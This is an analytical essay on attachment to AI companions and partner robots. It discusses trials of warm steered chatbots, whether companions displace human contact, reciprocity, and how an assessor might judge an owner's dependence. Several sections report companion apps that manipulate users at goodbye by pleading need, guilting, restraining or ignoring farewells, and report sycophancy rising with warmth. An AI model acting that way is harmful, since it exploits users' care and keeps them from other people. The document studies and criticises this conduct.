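They varied how hard a chatbot tried to form a relationship, much as a pharmacologist varies a dose. The chatbot ran on Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model. The researchers trained a steering vector, which is a list of numbers that shifts the model's replies in one direction when added to its internal activations. They trained it on pairs of replies, one warm and personal and the other formal. If *A* is the model's activations at one layer and *v* is the steering vector, the chatbot produced its reply from

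*A* + λ*v*,

where λ sets the dose. The researchers used five values of λ: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. With a positive λ, the model joked, expressed emotion and claimed to have had experiences. With a negative λ, it was cold and formal. Users could not easily talk the steered model out of its manner, as they can with a chatbot that is only following written instructions.

In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment determined the value of λ, whether they discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The other 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

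At first, the warmer models (λ above zero) were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Participants never found the warmer models more helpful.

Averaged over the month, the warmer models also raised sadness at parting by 6 points and the feeling of being understood by 10. Across all versions, sadness rose about 1.9 points a week while feeling understood fell about 1.7, and both trends were steeper with warmer models. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement also fades in human relationships, but the sense of connection deepens in healthy ones.

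Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at about λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was equivalent to λ = 0.28, which is below the peak but approaching it. Memory mostly made no difference, which is a reason to doubt that the U1's long-term memory will by itself make owners attached. Warm models without memory even gave people the impression of being remembered.

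A month of talking to a warm chatbot did not improve people's psychosocial health. The difference between warmer and colder models was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health, neither distinguishable from zero. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm model, but this effect shrank over the month. Those who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. However, the personal group was no worse off than people who had only one session, while the politics group was better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the personal conversations were a missed opportunity rather than directly harmful, though people were not randomly assigned to the trials.

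### The people who wanted the chatbot more and liked it less

Kirk and colleagues then estimated whether each person's liking for the chatbot rose or fell over the month. They did the same for sadness at parting, which they treated as a measure of wanting.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

They see signs of dependency in the 23.0% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. This profile was more common among people who discussed personal matters with a warm model than among those who discussed politics with a cold one. There was one extra case for every 11 people exposed to both risk factors (about 91 per 1,000), and one for every 23 people exposed to only one (about 43 per 1,000).

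The odds ratio for the two risk factors together was 1.70, and the difference was 91 per 1,000. These figures imply that roughly 180 in 1,000 people had the profile in the group that had cold conversations about politics, compared with 270 in 1,000 in the group that had warm, personal conversations. About two-thirds of the cases in the second group would therefore have been expected even if its conversations had been cold and about politics.

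The 23.0% also looks less alarming next to the other figures in the table. Wanting rose in 68.2% of people and liking fell in 41.1%. If the two changes had been unrelated, about 28% of people (0.682 × 0.411) would have shown both. The actual figure is lower, so liking fell less often among people who came to want the chatbot more.

The measure of wanting was a single statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreeing with it is much milder than the protest and searching of separation distress, but it does seem to reflect something real. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so staying to say goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Of those who took part, 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness than the others (66 against 36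 on the 100-point scale).

The profile is based on the direction of two trends over four weeks and is not a diagnosis. Someone could fit it without having lost sleep, friends or money. The trial paid participants to have short text chats with a chatbot they had not chosen, which makes it good evidence about cause. But someone who spends 169,800 yuan on a robot partner has chosen it, lives with it and can talk to it all evening, so the trial can't show how many such owners would come to harm.

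### Whether companions crowd out other people

An owner who talks to a robot for three hours a day might otherwise have spent that time watching television, so the hours alone don't show that the robot is replacing people. In the survey of American teenagers that De Freitas cites, a third had chosen an AI companion over a person for a conversation about something important or serious. These teenagers replaced a person in particular conversations, but they may still have as many friends as before.

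Comparing users with non-users is little help, since lonely people are more likely to want a companion. Researchers need to either assign people to use one or follow them long enough to see whether the use or the loneliness came first.

In 2025 Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, published a four-week trial in which they randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. Heavier users were lonelier and socialised less, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so loneliness could have caused the heavy use. Folk and Dunn followed people for 12 months to test whether turning to AI for companionship predicts later loneliness, and whether loneliness predicts turning to AI. This design can show which came first, but a third factor, such as a divorce, could still cause both. De Freitas considers these the strongest studies behind the concern that AI companions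 replace human contact, but notes that neither had a comparison group without AI.

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games every day for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on their loneliness, social health or relationships with other people.

*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 users of AI companions, then had 110 of them talk to a plain new chatbot once a week for four weeks. Participants' views of their own companion strongly predicted their views of the new chatbot, and the two converged from the third week. Users evidently bring much of the relationship with them, which is another reason to be careful about blaming the product for differences between users and non-users.

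| Study | What chance decided | Can it separate cause from selection? |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, 4 weeks | Warmth, topic and memory | Yes, for those features, but not for using a chatbot at all |
| MIT and OpenAI, 4 weeks | Kind of chatbot and conversation | Yes, for those features, but not for hours of use |
| Folk and Dunn, 12 months | Nothing | Only partly, by showing which came first |
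| Guingrich and Graziano, 21 days | Companion or word games | Yes |
| Hwang and colleagues, 4 weeks | Nothing | No |
| Zhao and colleagues, 14 days | How long to give up AI assistants | Yes, but mostly for people who used AI for work |

The best evidence of displacement is the trial by Zhao and colleagues, whose participants met more people once they gave up AI assistants. Guingrich and Graziano's result suggests that using a companion for three weeks has little effect on the average person's social life. An average effect of zero could still mean that some people gained and others lost, and no trial has lasted long enough to detect friendships that lapse over a year. An assessor will learn more about an owner from that person's history than from any of these averages.

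### Addiction as a rival explanation

Kirk and colleagues borrowed the distinction between wanting and liking from research on addiction. Wanting is the drive to seek something out, and liking is the pleasure of having it. They usually go together, but a drug user may crave a drug that no longer gives much pleasure. If companions affect people in the same way, an owner's devotion to her robot would be a symptom of addiction, and whether the robot serves as a safe haven or secure base would be irrelevant.

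The two theories make different predictions about several things.

| | Addiction | Attachment | What researchers have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking over time | Falls while wanting grows | Novelty fades, but a good bond deepens | The appeal of warm chatbots fell and sadness at parting rose, but in individuals the two tended to move together |
| A stronger dose | Usually more dependence | More only if it makes the figure seem more responsive | Attachment peaked at a moderate dose |
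| A substitute | Anything with the same effect will do | Only this figure will do | AIBO owners waited for their own dogs, but companion users soon saw a new chatbot much as they saw their own |
| When wanting is strongest | When something prompts the habit | Under threat, including the threat of losing the figure | Sadness rose most in the final week, before people lost daily access |

The chatbot's falling appeal is consistent with either addiction or attachment, since both can involve wanting something without liking it. Bowlby notes that an attachment can develop despite repeated punishment from the attachment figure. A child who clings to a harsh parent wants that parent without enjoying their company, and nobody would call the child an addict. Participants came to feel less understood by the chatbot, which counts against the idea that they were forming good attachments but doesn't show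 that they were becoming addicted.

The timing of the sadness and the dose-response curve both fit addiction poorly. Kirk and colleagues note that higher doses usually intensify an addiction, whereas people resisted the most relationship-seeking model. They also found none of the harms that people with severe addictions suffer and persist through. They think displacement is a better description, with heavy use crowding out healthier activities. Guingrich and Graziano found that four weeks after their trial the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which counts against the view that companions are inherently addictive.

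Attachment theory fits these data somewhat better, but four weeks of ten-minute chats is far too short to form the kind of attachment adult couples have. The review Dolan describes was just as cautious about both explanations.

An assessor can often tell behavioural addiction from attachment in an individual owner. An owner who spends hours with any companion she can find, gets little comfort from it and has repeatedly failed to cut down looks more like someone with an addiction, while one who wants only her own robot, and wants it most when she is frightened, looks attached. Either owner could be losing her friends, so the same test for harm applies to both.

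### Why the partner role raises the stakes

When a human partner takes first place among someone's attachment figures, other people move down the ranking. *Attachment networks in young adults* compared how much people relied on partners and friends as a secure base. Reliance on a partner averaged 6.4 for people in shorter relationships and 9.7 for those in longer ones. Reliance on friends averaged 7.4 for single people and 4.7 for people in longer relationships.

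An owner who turns to her friends less after acquiring a robot partner is doing what people commonly do when they fall in love, so the assessor should not count this alone as harm. But the robot takes first place among those she turns to without bringing what a human partner usually does, such as a family, a second set of friends and someone to drive her to the hospital. When the robot breaks, the person who used to come second may no longer be in the habit of responding when she needs support.

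Exclusivity makes this worse. A robot that plays a friend leaves its owner free to have other friends, but many people believe that someone with a partner should not look for another. An owner who thinks of herself as taken may stop dating even if the robot never asks her to. *Problematic Love Behaviors and Correlated Factors*, a review of research on couples, links emotional dependence to a need for exclusivity, fear of loneliness and low autonomy. An owner with these traits might find it particularly hard to spend an evening away from a partner who is always at home.

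The machine's manner could also encourage her to stay in. When Kirk and colleagues increased λ from −1.5 to 1.5, the model's score for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rose from 37% to 89%. A very warm machine is more likely than a human partner to agree when she says that her friends are not worth the effort. Some companion apps also make users feel guilty for leaving.

The dose-response curve suggests that a machine that declares its love all day may put many people off, as λ = 1 did in the trial. But the participants were a cross-section of the UK population, and someone who buys a robot partner presumably wants more warmth than they did.

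Giving up dating is not always a loss either. An 80-year-old widow who has no wish to remarry loses nothing if her robot takes the place of a husband. The assessor should ask what the owner wanted before she had the robot and whether she still feels free to change her mind.

### Two owners with the same hours and the same distress

Noreen and Bashir are invented examples. She is 63 and retired, and he is 59 and translates manuals at home. Both live alone and bought the same model of partner robot 14 months ago. Each spent about 12 hours a week with the robot in the third month and now spends 21. When the robots were away for a ten-day repair, both owners rated their distress at 8 out of 10 and slept about five hours a night instead of seven.

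On hours of use and distress, an assessor could not tell them apart. Their calendars, phone records and clinic letters show a difference.

| | Noreen, year before | Noreen, past year | Bashir, year before | Bashir, past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenings with other people, per month | 4 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| People contacted in a typical week | 5 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Nights away from home | 2 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
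| Missed clinic appointments | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Noreen spends time with the robot mostly when she used to watch television. She hadn't visited her cousin in Cork for six years because she dreaded the journey. After talking it through with the robot over several weeks, she went, and she has been back twice. She relies on the robot more than she used to, but she also does more in the rest of her life.

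Bashir took the hours he spends with the robot from his Tuesday choir, Sunday lunch with his brother and, more recently, mornings when he should have been at the diabetes clinic. He gave up the choir in the fourth month. The assessor finds no other explanation. The choir still meets, he has not quarrelled with anyone, and his health was stable until he began missing appointments. He says he misses the singing. He has twice promised his brother he would come back to Sunday lunch, and both times he stayed at home with the robot.

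The best evidence that the robot was keeping Bashir from other people comes from the ten days it was away for repair. During that time he went to the choir once and had lunch with his brother twice, but he stopped again within a week of the robot's return. He may have gone only because he was upset and wanted company, and a single episode proves little, but it shows that he was still able to go.

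On this evidence, Bashir's dependence has harmed his relationships, and the missed appointments put his health at risk. His broken promises suggest he has lost some freedom of action too. He may well enjoy his evenings with the robot, as the people in Kirk and colleagues' trial felt better after talking to a warm chatbot, but that doesn't make up for an untreated illness.

If Bashir had lost much of his hearing in the fourth month, the same figures would mean something different. He might have left the choir because he could no longer follow the music, and avoided lunches because he couldn't hear his brother. The robot could then have been the only companion he could adjust to suit his hearing, and blaming it for his isolation would be a mistake.

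Noreen would still be at risk if the manufacturer shut down its servers. But she is not being harmed now, and her 21 hours a week are no reason for the assessor to tell her to use the robot less.

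## What follows from the robot having nothing at stake

Noreen sees more people than she did before she bought her robot, but a friend could still tell her the relationship is a sham. Only Noreen has something at stake in it. If she fell ill, lost her temper or stopped loving the robot, it would be no worse off. The relationship lacks reciprocal vulnerability, the condition in which each partner can hurt the other and needs something from them.

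### What a human partner risks

Suppose a man sits up all night beside his wife's hospital bed. He is tired and has work in the morning, and he could have gone home, so his staying shows her that she matters to him. He can also refuse her things, so his agreement is worth having. And she can hurt him, which gives her a reason to be careful with him even when she is in pain. A robot in the same chair gives up nothing by staying. It may display tiredness or hurt feelings, but only because of how somebody designed or trained it. Michael Tam promises that UBTech's robot "will always be loyal", but the robot can't choose to leave, as the husband could.

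Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, has objected to machine companions on these grounds for years. Loh and Loh (2023), in *Social Robotics and the Good Life*, quote her 2010 claim that "simulated love is never love". She returns to the subject in her book *Artificial Intimacy* (2026). In an interview about the book, The Good Men Project's *My Chatbot Is My Boyfriend. What's the Harm?* (2026), she imagines someone getting up after a wonderful conversation with ChatGPT. She says the chatbot doesn't care whether that person goes off to cook pasta or commit suicide, and that "there is nobody there who cares about you".

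The roboticist Matthias Scheutz was more concerned with what a one-way bond allows other people to do. In *Robots, Ethics, and Intimacy*, Borenstein and Arkin cite his 2011 warning about the harm such bonds could cause. He later joined Law and colleagues in warning about influence that the owner doesn't notice. An owner who loves her robot may well do what it suggests, and the manufacturer has a lot of influence over those suggestions.

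The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh is less hostile to displays of vulnerability. His *Artificial Companions* (2011) argues that a robot can become a companion only if people can feel empathy for it, which requires it to mirror human vulnerabilities. By empathy he means feeling with another, rather than working out what the other feels. He sympathises with the worry that mirrored vulnerability deceives people, but thinks the worry is hard to justify, because appearances matter in all social relations and the concept of deception is itself problematic. A Lancaster University summary of his position compares such relationships to children's relationships with teddy bears. One difference is that a child makes up her teddy bear's troubles herself, while the robot's user responds to troubles that a company made up.

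If Coeckelbergh is right, designers could make a robot acceptable as a companion by having it display vulnerability, but Turkle would call that display a lie.

Nyholm and Frank conclude in *From Sex Robots to Love Robots* that mutual love between a person and a sex robot is possible in principle but hard to achieve. They discuss three ideas about love: that lovers are a good match, that they value each other as particular individuals, and that they are steadfastly committed. A manufacturer could probably build a robot that suits its owner. Commitment is much harder, because it means staying when one could have left. A committed robot would therefore have to be able to leave, and someone who had just paid 169,800 yuan for a robot partner might not want one that could.

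### Danaher's defence of robot friendship

The philosopher John Danaher thinks critics ask too much of robots. In an essay for IEET, a technology think tank, he describes the kind of friendship Aristotle valued most, in which two people share values and make each other better. This kind of friendship is usually thought to require mutual interests, honesty, equality and time together in varied circumstances. Critics say a robot can't meet these conditions because it has no inner life.

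Danaher replies that nobody has direct access to a human friend's inner life either. People judge their friends by how they behave, so if a robot's performance became good enough, its owner would have the same grounds for calling it a friend. He admits this is "a tough sell".

People have only behaviour to go on, but some behaviour is better evidence of caring. The husband's night in hospital is good evidence because people who don't care about someone seldom do that for them. The robot's night is weaker evidence because the robot gives up nothing by staying, and the manufacturer had a commercial reason to make it look devoted.

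Danaher has a better argument, which doesn't require robots to have feelings. Friendships based on usefulness or pleasure are also valuable, and they can be one-sided. His tennis partner could lie to him about his job and family without spoiling their games. Danaher also describes Boomer, a bomb-disposal robot destroyed in Iraq. The soldiers who worked with Boomer gave it a military funeral with a 21-gun salute. They benefited from working with it, even if it got nothing in return.

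This defence holds only if "we can keep relationship types separate in our minds". Danaher also accepts that a lie does much more damage when the person deceived believes the friendship is of Aristotle's highest kind. A company that advertises "an endless love" makes it harder for buyers to keep the types separate. His argument is therefore a good defence of a robot sold as pleasant company, but a weaker defence of one in the partner role.

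### Attachment figures that need nothing back

Ainsworth's criteria for an attachment all concern whom the attached person prefers, misses and goes to for comfort, not what the attachment figure feels. Several familiar attachments are very unequal.

| Who is attached | To whom | What the figure needs from that person |
|---|---|---|
| An infant | A parent | Not protection, though the parent would be devastated to lose the child |
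| A therapy client | A therapist | A fee, but not comfort |
| A pet owner | A dog | Food, shelter and care |
| A believer | God | Nothing, on many believers' view |
| A robot's owner | The robot | Electricity and repairs, though the robot doesn't suffer without them |

The table doesn't prove that an attachment figure can have nothing at stake, because a parent has much at stake, a therapist can decline to continue, and a dog can be hurt. The bond with God comes closest to the robot's case. Khan and Blagrove point out that the figure in Granqvist and colleagues' research has no body, doesn't reciprocate and is physically absent, yet believers' relationships met the criteria.

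But most believers think that God loves them, while Noreen may know that her robot doesn't love her. The research on believers shows that people can become attached without any reciprocation that an observer could record, but not whether they can become attached to something they are sure doesn't care. De Freitas also cites ties to celebrities and objects as attachments without a mutual relationship. These ties are closer to Noreen's situation but are weaker attachments, since a treasured ring may comfort its owner without helping her to explore.

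An attached person needs some expectation that her attachment figure will respond when she needs help. She can expect this of a robot without thinking that it loves her, just as she expects a smoke alarm to go off in a fire. An assessor should therefore not rule out attachment just because the robot has no feelings.

De Freitas calls AI companions reciprocal because they respond to what a person says and does, which a photograph of a celebrity can't do. A robot is also reciprocal in this sense, but it lacks reciprocal vulnerability because nothing the owner says or does can hurt it.

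Eva Weber-Guskar, a philosopher whose chapter on the companion app Replika appears in Loh and Loh's collection, takes a similar middle position. She holds that a relationship with Replika is not comparable to one between people, but that the lack of emotional mutuality is not a reason to reject such relationships in general.

### Where reciprocity belongs

Reciprocity matters in the adult pair bond, in which partners take turns protecting each other. A robot can comfort its owner when she is upset, but it never needs comfort itself, so her caregiving system has nothing to respond to. A robot could therefore be an attachment figure and still fail as a partner.

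A robot can fail as a partner without doing harm. Wen spends her nights moving frightened patients around a hospital, and she may be glad that nobody at home needs looking after. A retired widower who has nobody else to care for might miss being needed, and a robot that comforts him wouldn't need him.

Khan and Blagrove describe a similar gap in the biology of bonding with robots. When two animals bond, oxytocin and dopamine help make each one's company more rewarding to the other, creating a feedback loop in which each partner strengthens the other's bond. A robot can give the cues that start this process in a person, but it has no system of its own for the interaction to change, so the loop is not closed. Khan and Blagrove say it is an open question whether a person needs a closed loop to form a bond or an attachment.

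They mention that researchers are trying to close this gap by developing a robot with simulated oxytocin, vasopressin and dopamine, so that its social behaviour would depend on its history with a particular user. A robot with a good memory already treats a familiar user differently, so this may be a smaller change than it sounds. Neither a memory nor a simulated hormone would by itself give the robot anything to lose.

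An experiment could answer part of the question. Khan and Blagrove suggest that studies of whether a person and a robot synchronize should add a session in which the robot follows a pre-recorded schedule and ignores what the person does. If people's bodies settled just as well with the recording, that effect, at least, wouldn't depend on the robot adjusting to them.

### What owners believe about the robot

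Critics of one-sided bonds often treat three harms as one, although the evidence for each is very different. The owner may hold false beliefs about the robot's inner life. She may get out of practice at caring for people and compromising with them. Or a company may exploit her willingness to care.

False belief is the most discussed of the three, and the usual remedy is to tell users plainly that they are dealing with a machine. This works only if people who know the truth stop responding as they would to a person. A Reddit post from around 2022, reproduced in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, suggests that some do not. The writer, a Replika user, begins, "I know this is an AI, a program," then describes realising that the companion's existence depended on their conversations, and asks how it could go on if they ever had to stop. The user found this so troubling that they had not spoken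 to the companion in the day or so since.

Telling this user that Replika was software would have achieved nothing. Turkle's explanation is that people love what they nurture. She saw this with Tamagotchis, Furbies, AIBO and Paro long before chatbots could hold a conversation. A child can feed a Tamagotchi without first deciding whether it has feelings.

Deception is a more serious charge against what a company tells its customers than against a robot's facial expressions. Philosophers can disagree about whether a robot's sad face is a lie, but an executive who says that a robot "will love you unconditionally" is making a claim about a product to people who may buy it. We don't know how many buyers take this claim literally, though a survey could measure this fairly cheaply.

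### Practice in caring and compromise

Borenstein and Arkin ask how a "risk-free" relationship would affect someone's mental and social development. A manufacturer presumably wouldn't program a robot to break up with its owner, so she would avoid the emotional highs and lows of a human relationship. After five years of deciding alone what to watch and when to go to bed, she might find it hard to live with a person whose preferences differed from hers.

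Danaher calls a version of this the corrosion problem. People who get used to robots that exist for their pleasure might start to treat their human friends the same way. He thinks the fear is overstated and suggests that robots might also benefit human relationships. Treating a robot as a person might extend someone's concern for others. And if a robot took over some of an old man's physical care, his friends could visit him as friends rather than carers.

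There is very little evidence for either view. The trials of whether companions displace people measured things like loneliness and time spent socialising, which don't show how considerate anyone is. Researchers could watch people settle disagreements with a sibling or housemate, then watch them again after they had lived with a robot for a year. The CNRS Ethics Committee (2024), which advises France's national research agency, recommended large, long-term studies of how widespread use of social robots affects relationships between people. Until somebody does that research, an assessor can only ask people who have to share decisions with the owner whether she has become harder to deal with.

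A partner that makes no demands could also help some people. Borenstein and Arkin mention those who find it difficult to form bonds because of bad experiences, shyness or a disability. A woman who looks after a father with dementia all day already gets plenty of practice at caring, and in the evening she may want company she doesn't have to look after. Someone who has left a violent marriage might value being able to say no without watching for a reaction. Borenstein and Arkin present this benefit only as a possibility, and they suspect that a robot that can never rebuff its owner may come to seem less real and less satisfying.

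All these benefits depend on the robot making no demands. A companion that acts as if it had something at stake burdens its user as a needy partner would, even though it needs nothing.

### How feigned need makes leaving harder

De Freitas has proposed an explanation of how this works, which he calls caregiving-system capture. Laid out step by step, it runs as follows.

1. The companion talks as if it had troubles, fears and a life of its own.
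2. The user becomes attached to it and goes to it for comfort.
3. The user says that they are leaving.
4. The companion displays distress, which activates the user's caregiving system.
5. Leaving now has two costs. The user gives up a source of comfort and also abandons someone who seems to need them.
6. The user stays longer, and the company benefits, since most companion apps make more money from people who use them more.

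De Freitas thinks this might also explain how companions come to replace people. The usual explanations are that the companion satisfies the user's need for company or lets them avoid the unpredictability of other humans. He suggests that users may also be giving a machine the care they would otherwise have given a person. He expects older people to be especially vulnerable if they have lost the family or pets they used to look after. He is also concerned about adolescents, whose sensitivity to others develops faster than their impulse control.

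He presents the capture of the caregiving system as largely specific to AI companions, but in his own comparison pets and people elicit care too. A dog that whines at the door also makes it hard to go out. The AI companion differs because it doesn't need the user to stay, and a company profits if they do.

De Freitas makes two testable predictions but reports no test of either. If researchers strengthened some users' attachment, for instance through personalisation or repeated conversations, displays of distress should delay those users more than others. Feeling responsible for the AI should also help to explain why some users withdraw from people, even after accounting for how much comfort they get from it.

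### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

The direct evidence comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), which first examines whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all, since many might just close the app. The share of conversations containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2% across three datasets. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one, and the rate passed 50% among the longest. Users who say goodbye, and so give the company a chance to intervene before they leave, are therefore often the most engaged.

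The team then audited six companion apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and then said it was leaving. The researchers did this 200 times for each app and sorted the 1,200 replies by hand.

PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the five apps that used these tactics. The average for all six is about 31%. De Freitas's later account of caregiving capture mentions only the five, and so unfortunately leaves out the evidence from Flourish that a companion app can let people leave without manipulating them.

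| Tactic | Example or description | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% |
| Implying that the user is hurting the companion | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% |
| Pressing for an answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% |
| Hinting that the user will miss something | An offer to show the user a selfie | 15.5% |
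| Restraining the user | A description of grabbing the user's arm | 13.4% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as if the user had said nothing | 3.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic. Only the claim to be hurt clearly fits De Freitas's account of feigned need, and it appeared in roughly 79 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps, or about 8%. The audit is good evidence that these apps often made leaving awkward, but they appealed directly to the user's care much less often.

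The companions also behaved like this after four exchanges with a stranger, so the tactics didn't depend on any relationship. These results apply to the versions the team tested, and the apps may have since changed.

### Whether a plea of need works

De Freitas and colleagues next tested whether the tactics keep people talking. They had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative messages. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

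In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies, or a blander goodbye, from an imaginary app and then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something to miss | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
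| Pressure to answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea of need | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer than an ordinary, polite goodbye did. Manipulation may not explain all of the difference, because the goodbye closed the conversation while the other replies invited an answer. A friendly question about the user's evening would have been a useful comparison.

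The plea of need ("Please don't leave, I need you!") worked least well. One participant answered it with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Curiosity explained why people stayed for the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages in all five groups. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect of any tactic.

This fits poorly with the theory of caregiving capture, which predicts that people stay because they feel responsible. But the theory concerns users who are already attached, and nobody in these experiments had a companion they loved. The participants had known Jessie for only fifteen minutes. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues varied the length of the conversation and found that five minutes worked as well as fifteen, but they used only the hint, which relies on curiosity and doesn't require a relationship.

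Some participants did treat Jessie considerately. The team read 250 of the conversations that continued after the manipulative reply, and about 43% of these participants answered politely. When Jessie asked one of them whether it mattered to them at all, the participant replied, "You have been more than enough." All of them knew they were talking to an AI. Three-quarters of the 250 also repeated that they were leaving, so people often talked longer without changing their minds about leaving.

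Better evidence about attached users comes from Replika, although it is all self-reported. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* cites research in which users felt compelled to attend to the companion's needs, and reports from others who felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" it by deleting or neglecting their account. Companions sometimes made this worse by describing themselves as hurt or afraid. These reports fit De Freitas's theory well, but they can't show how common such guilt is or how long it keeps anyone from leaving.

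The ratings of the imaginary app suggest that companies are likely to keep the hint. It kept people longest and made them no more likely to want to stop using the app, so customer complaints won't get rid of it. People disliked pleas and restraint, though, and after the experiment with Jessie some went on Reddit to call the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive". One compared it to a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide.

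### Questions to ask about a product

An assessor can run a small version of the audit on an owner's robot or on another unit of the same model. The assessor should test a new account and, if the owner agrees, one with months of shared history, since the apps' audit covered only new acquaintances. Two people should judge the replies separately. The assessor needs several dozen goodbyes, because a single "Do you have to go?" means little. The assessor should also record the robot's movements, because a hand holding the owner's sleeve may be harder to ignore than a message.

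| Situation | Question | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|
| The user tries to leave | Does the reply let the conversation end? | It pleads, withholds a secret or ignores the goodbye |
| The user tries to leave | Does the robot's body or face make leaving harder? | It holds on, or looks distressed until the user sits down again |
| The user tries to leave | Does a long history change the reply? | Appeals become more frequent as the user becomes more attached |
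| The user sees friends | How does it respond to news of an evening out? | It displays jealousy, criticises the friend or asks the user to choose |
| The user sees friends | Does it ever suggest talking to a person? | It never does, even when the user is in serious trouble |
| The user neglects it | What happens after a week without contact? | It sends reproachful messages or describes having suffered |
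| The user neglects it | Can the user end the relationship without guilt? | It describes deletion as death or desertion |

Jealousy deserves particular attention in a partner robot because an owner may accept it as part of being in love. A human partner's jealousy can express a real fear of losing someone, which the couple can talk about. A robot has nobody to lose, so its displays of jealousy can only change how the owner feels and behaves. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests comparing the owner's life with what it would have been with a more responsibly designed companion. If she would have kept her friends had the robot not made jealous remarks, those remarks harmed her, even if she is better off with the robot than with no companion.

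A companion doesn't have to seem to suffer when its owner stops using it. A Tamagotchi died if its owner neglected it, which upset many children, but some well-kept ones grew up, found a partner and left home. A companion could have a similar ending for an owner who wants to stop using it.

Wen's psychologist checks the robot's log of the last 40 times Wen said goodbye before a shift. The robot wished her a good night 31 times and told her how lonely the flat would be the other nine times. Wen was late for work after two of those nine goodbyes and none of the 31, which could easily be a coincidence. When Wen mentioned that her sister was coming to stay, the robot asked whether Wen would still have time for it, but her sister came anyway. The psychologist records the remarks about loneliness and the question about the sister as faults in the product. She still thinks Wen's dependence does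 not look harmful so far.

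## Applying the criteria to language-model agents

A language-model agent has no body, but it can do much of what Wen's robot does. It can comfort her after a bad shift, remember what she told it last week and complain when she leaves for work. Ainsworth's criteria don't mention a body, and Khan and Blagrove accept that people could bond with an agent that lacks one. But several of the tests rely on the robot being a single object that stays in one place and sometimes goes away for repair, and none of this is true of an agent on a phone.

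| Criterion | Does it transfer? | What changes for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence and emotional significance | Unchanged | Nothing |
| Proximity seeking | Needs a new measure | Effort to reach the agent replaces contact time |
| Selectivity | Needs a new measure | The assessor varies the model, character, memories and account separately |
| Safe haven | Unchanged | A matched agent is easier to make |
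| Secure base | Needs a new measure | The user needs some time out of the agent's reach |
| Separation distress | Unchanged for outages, but updates need a new measure | The assessor records what the update altered |
| Effects on the body | Partly fails | An agent can't supply touch or warmth |

### Contact with an agent that is always at hand

Wen has to go home to be near her robot, but the user of a phone agent only has to take out the phone. Shu and colleagues point out that people often have to work for an attachment figure's attention, for instance by crying, whereas Replika users can easily get a reply at almost any time. When contact is this easy, people may seek it often even if they don't want it much.

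Xie and Pentina's 2022 study of Replika, an early attempt to apply attachment theory to chatbots, shows why it is hard to infer proximity seeking from how often people use an app. The 14 users they interviewed talked to Replika every day, for minutes or hours, often in spare moments or when they wanted support. De Freitas says these habits resemble proximity seeking, but Khan and Blagrove would not infer it from phone use, because people depend on their phones for other things. Conversations in which users wanted support are better evidence of proximity seeking than those that filled a spare moment. The study also predates ChatGPT, and 14 interviews can't show how common such habits were even then.

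An assessor can learn more about proximity seeking from what a user does when contact takes effort than from an hour of chatting on a train. A user might leave a dinner to find a signal, or pay for more messages after reaching a daily limit. In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 89 discussion threads on RedNote from the months in which several Chinese providers restricted or removed user-built agents. One poster hoped to learn technical skills and earn money to keep a companion available.

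### What the user is attached to

The user of a language-model agent interacts with a persona, a named character with its own manner and a remembered history. A model generates the persona's replies, a store of memories supplies its history, and an account with a company gives access to both. The company can change any of these without changing the others, so an assessor has to ask which of them the user would miss.

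Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that some users also distinguish their companion from the model. These users treated the model as a medium through which the companion spoke, and accused platforms of wiping the companion's memories. Shu and colleagues think that people attach to AI as an abstract expert system, and that its security, computing power and responsiveness matter more than the traits of any individual. If this is true of a particular user, her tie fails the criterion of selectivity and isn't an attachment in Ainsworth's sense.

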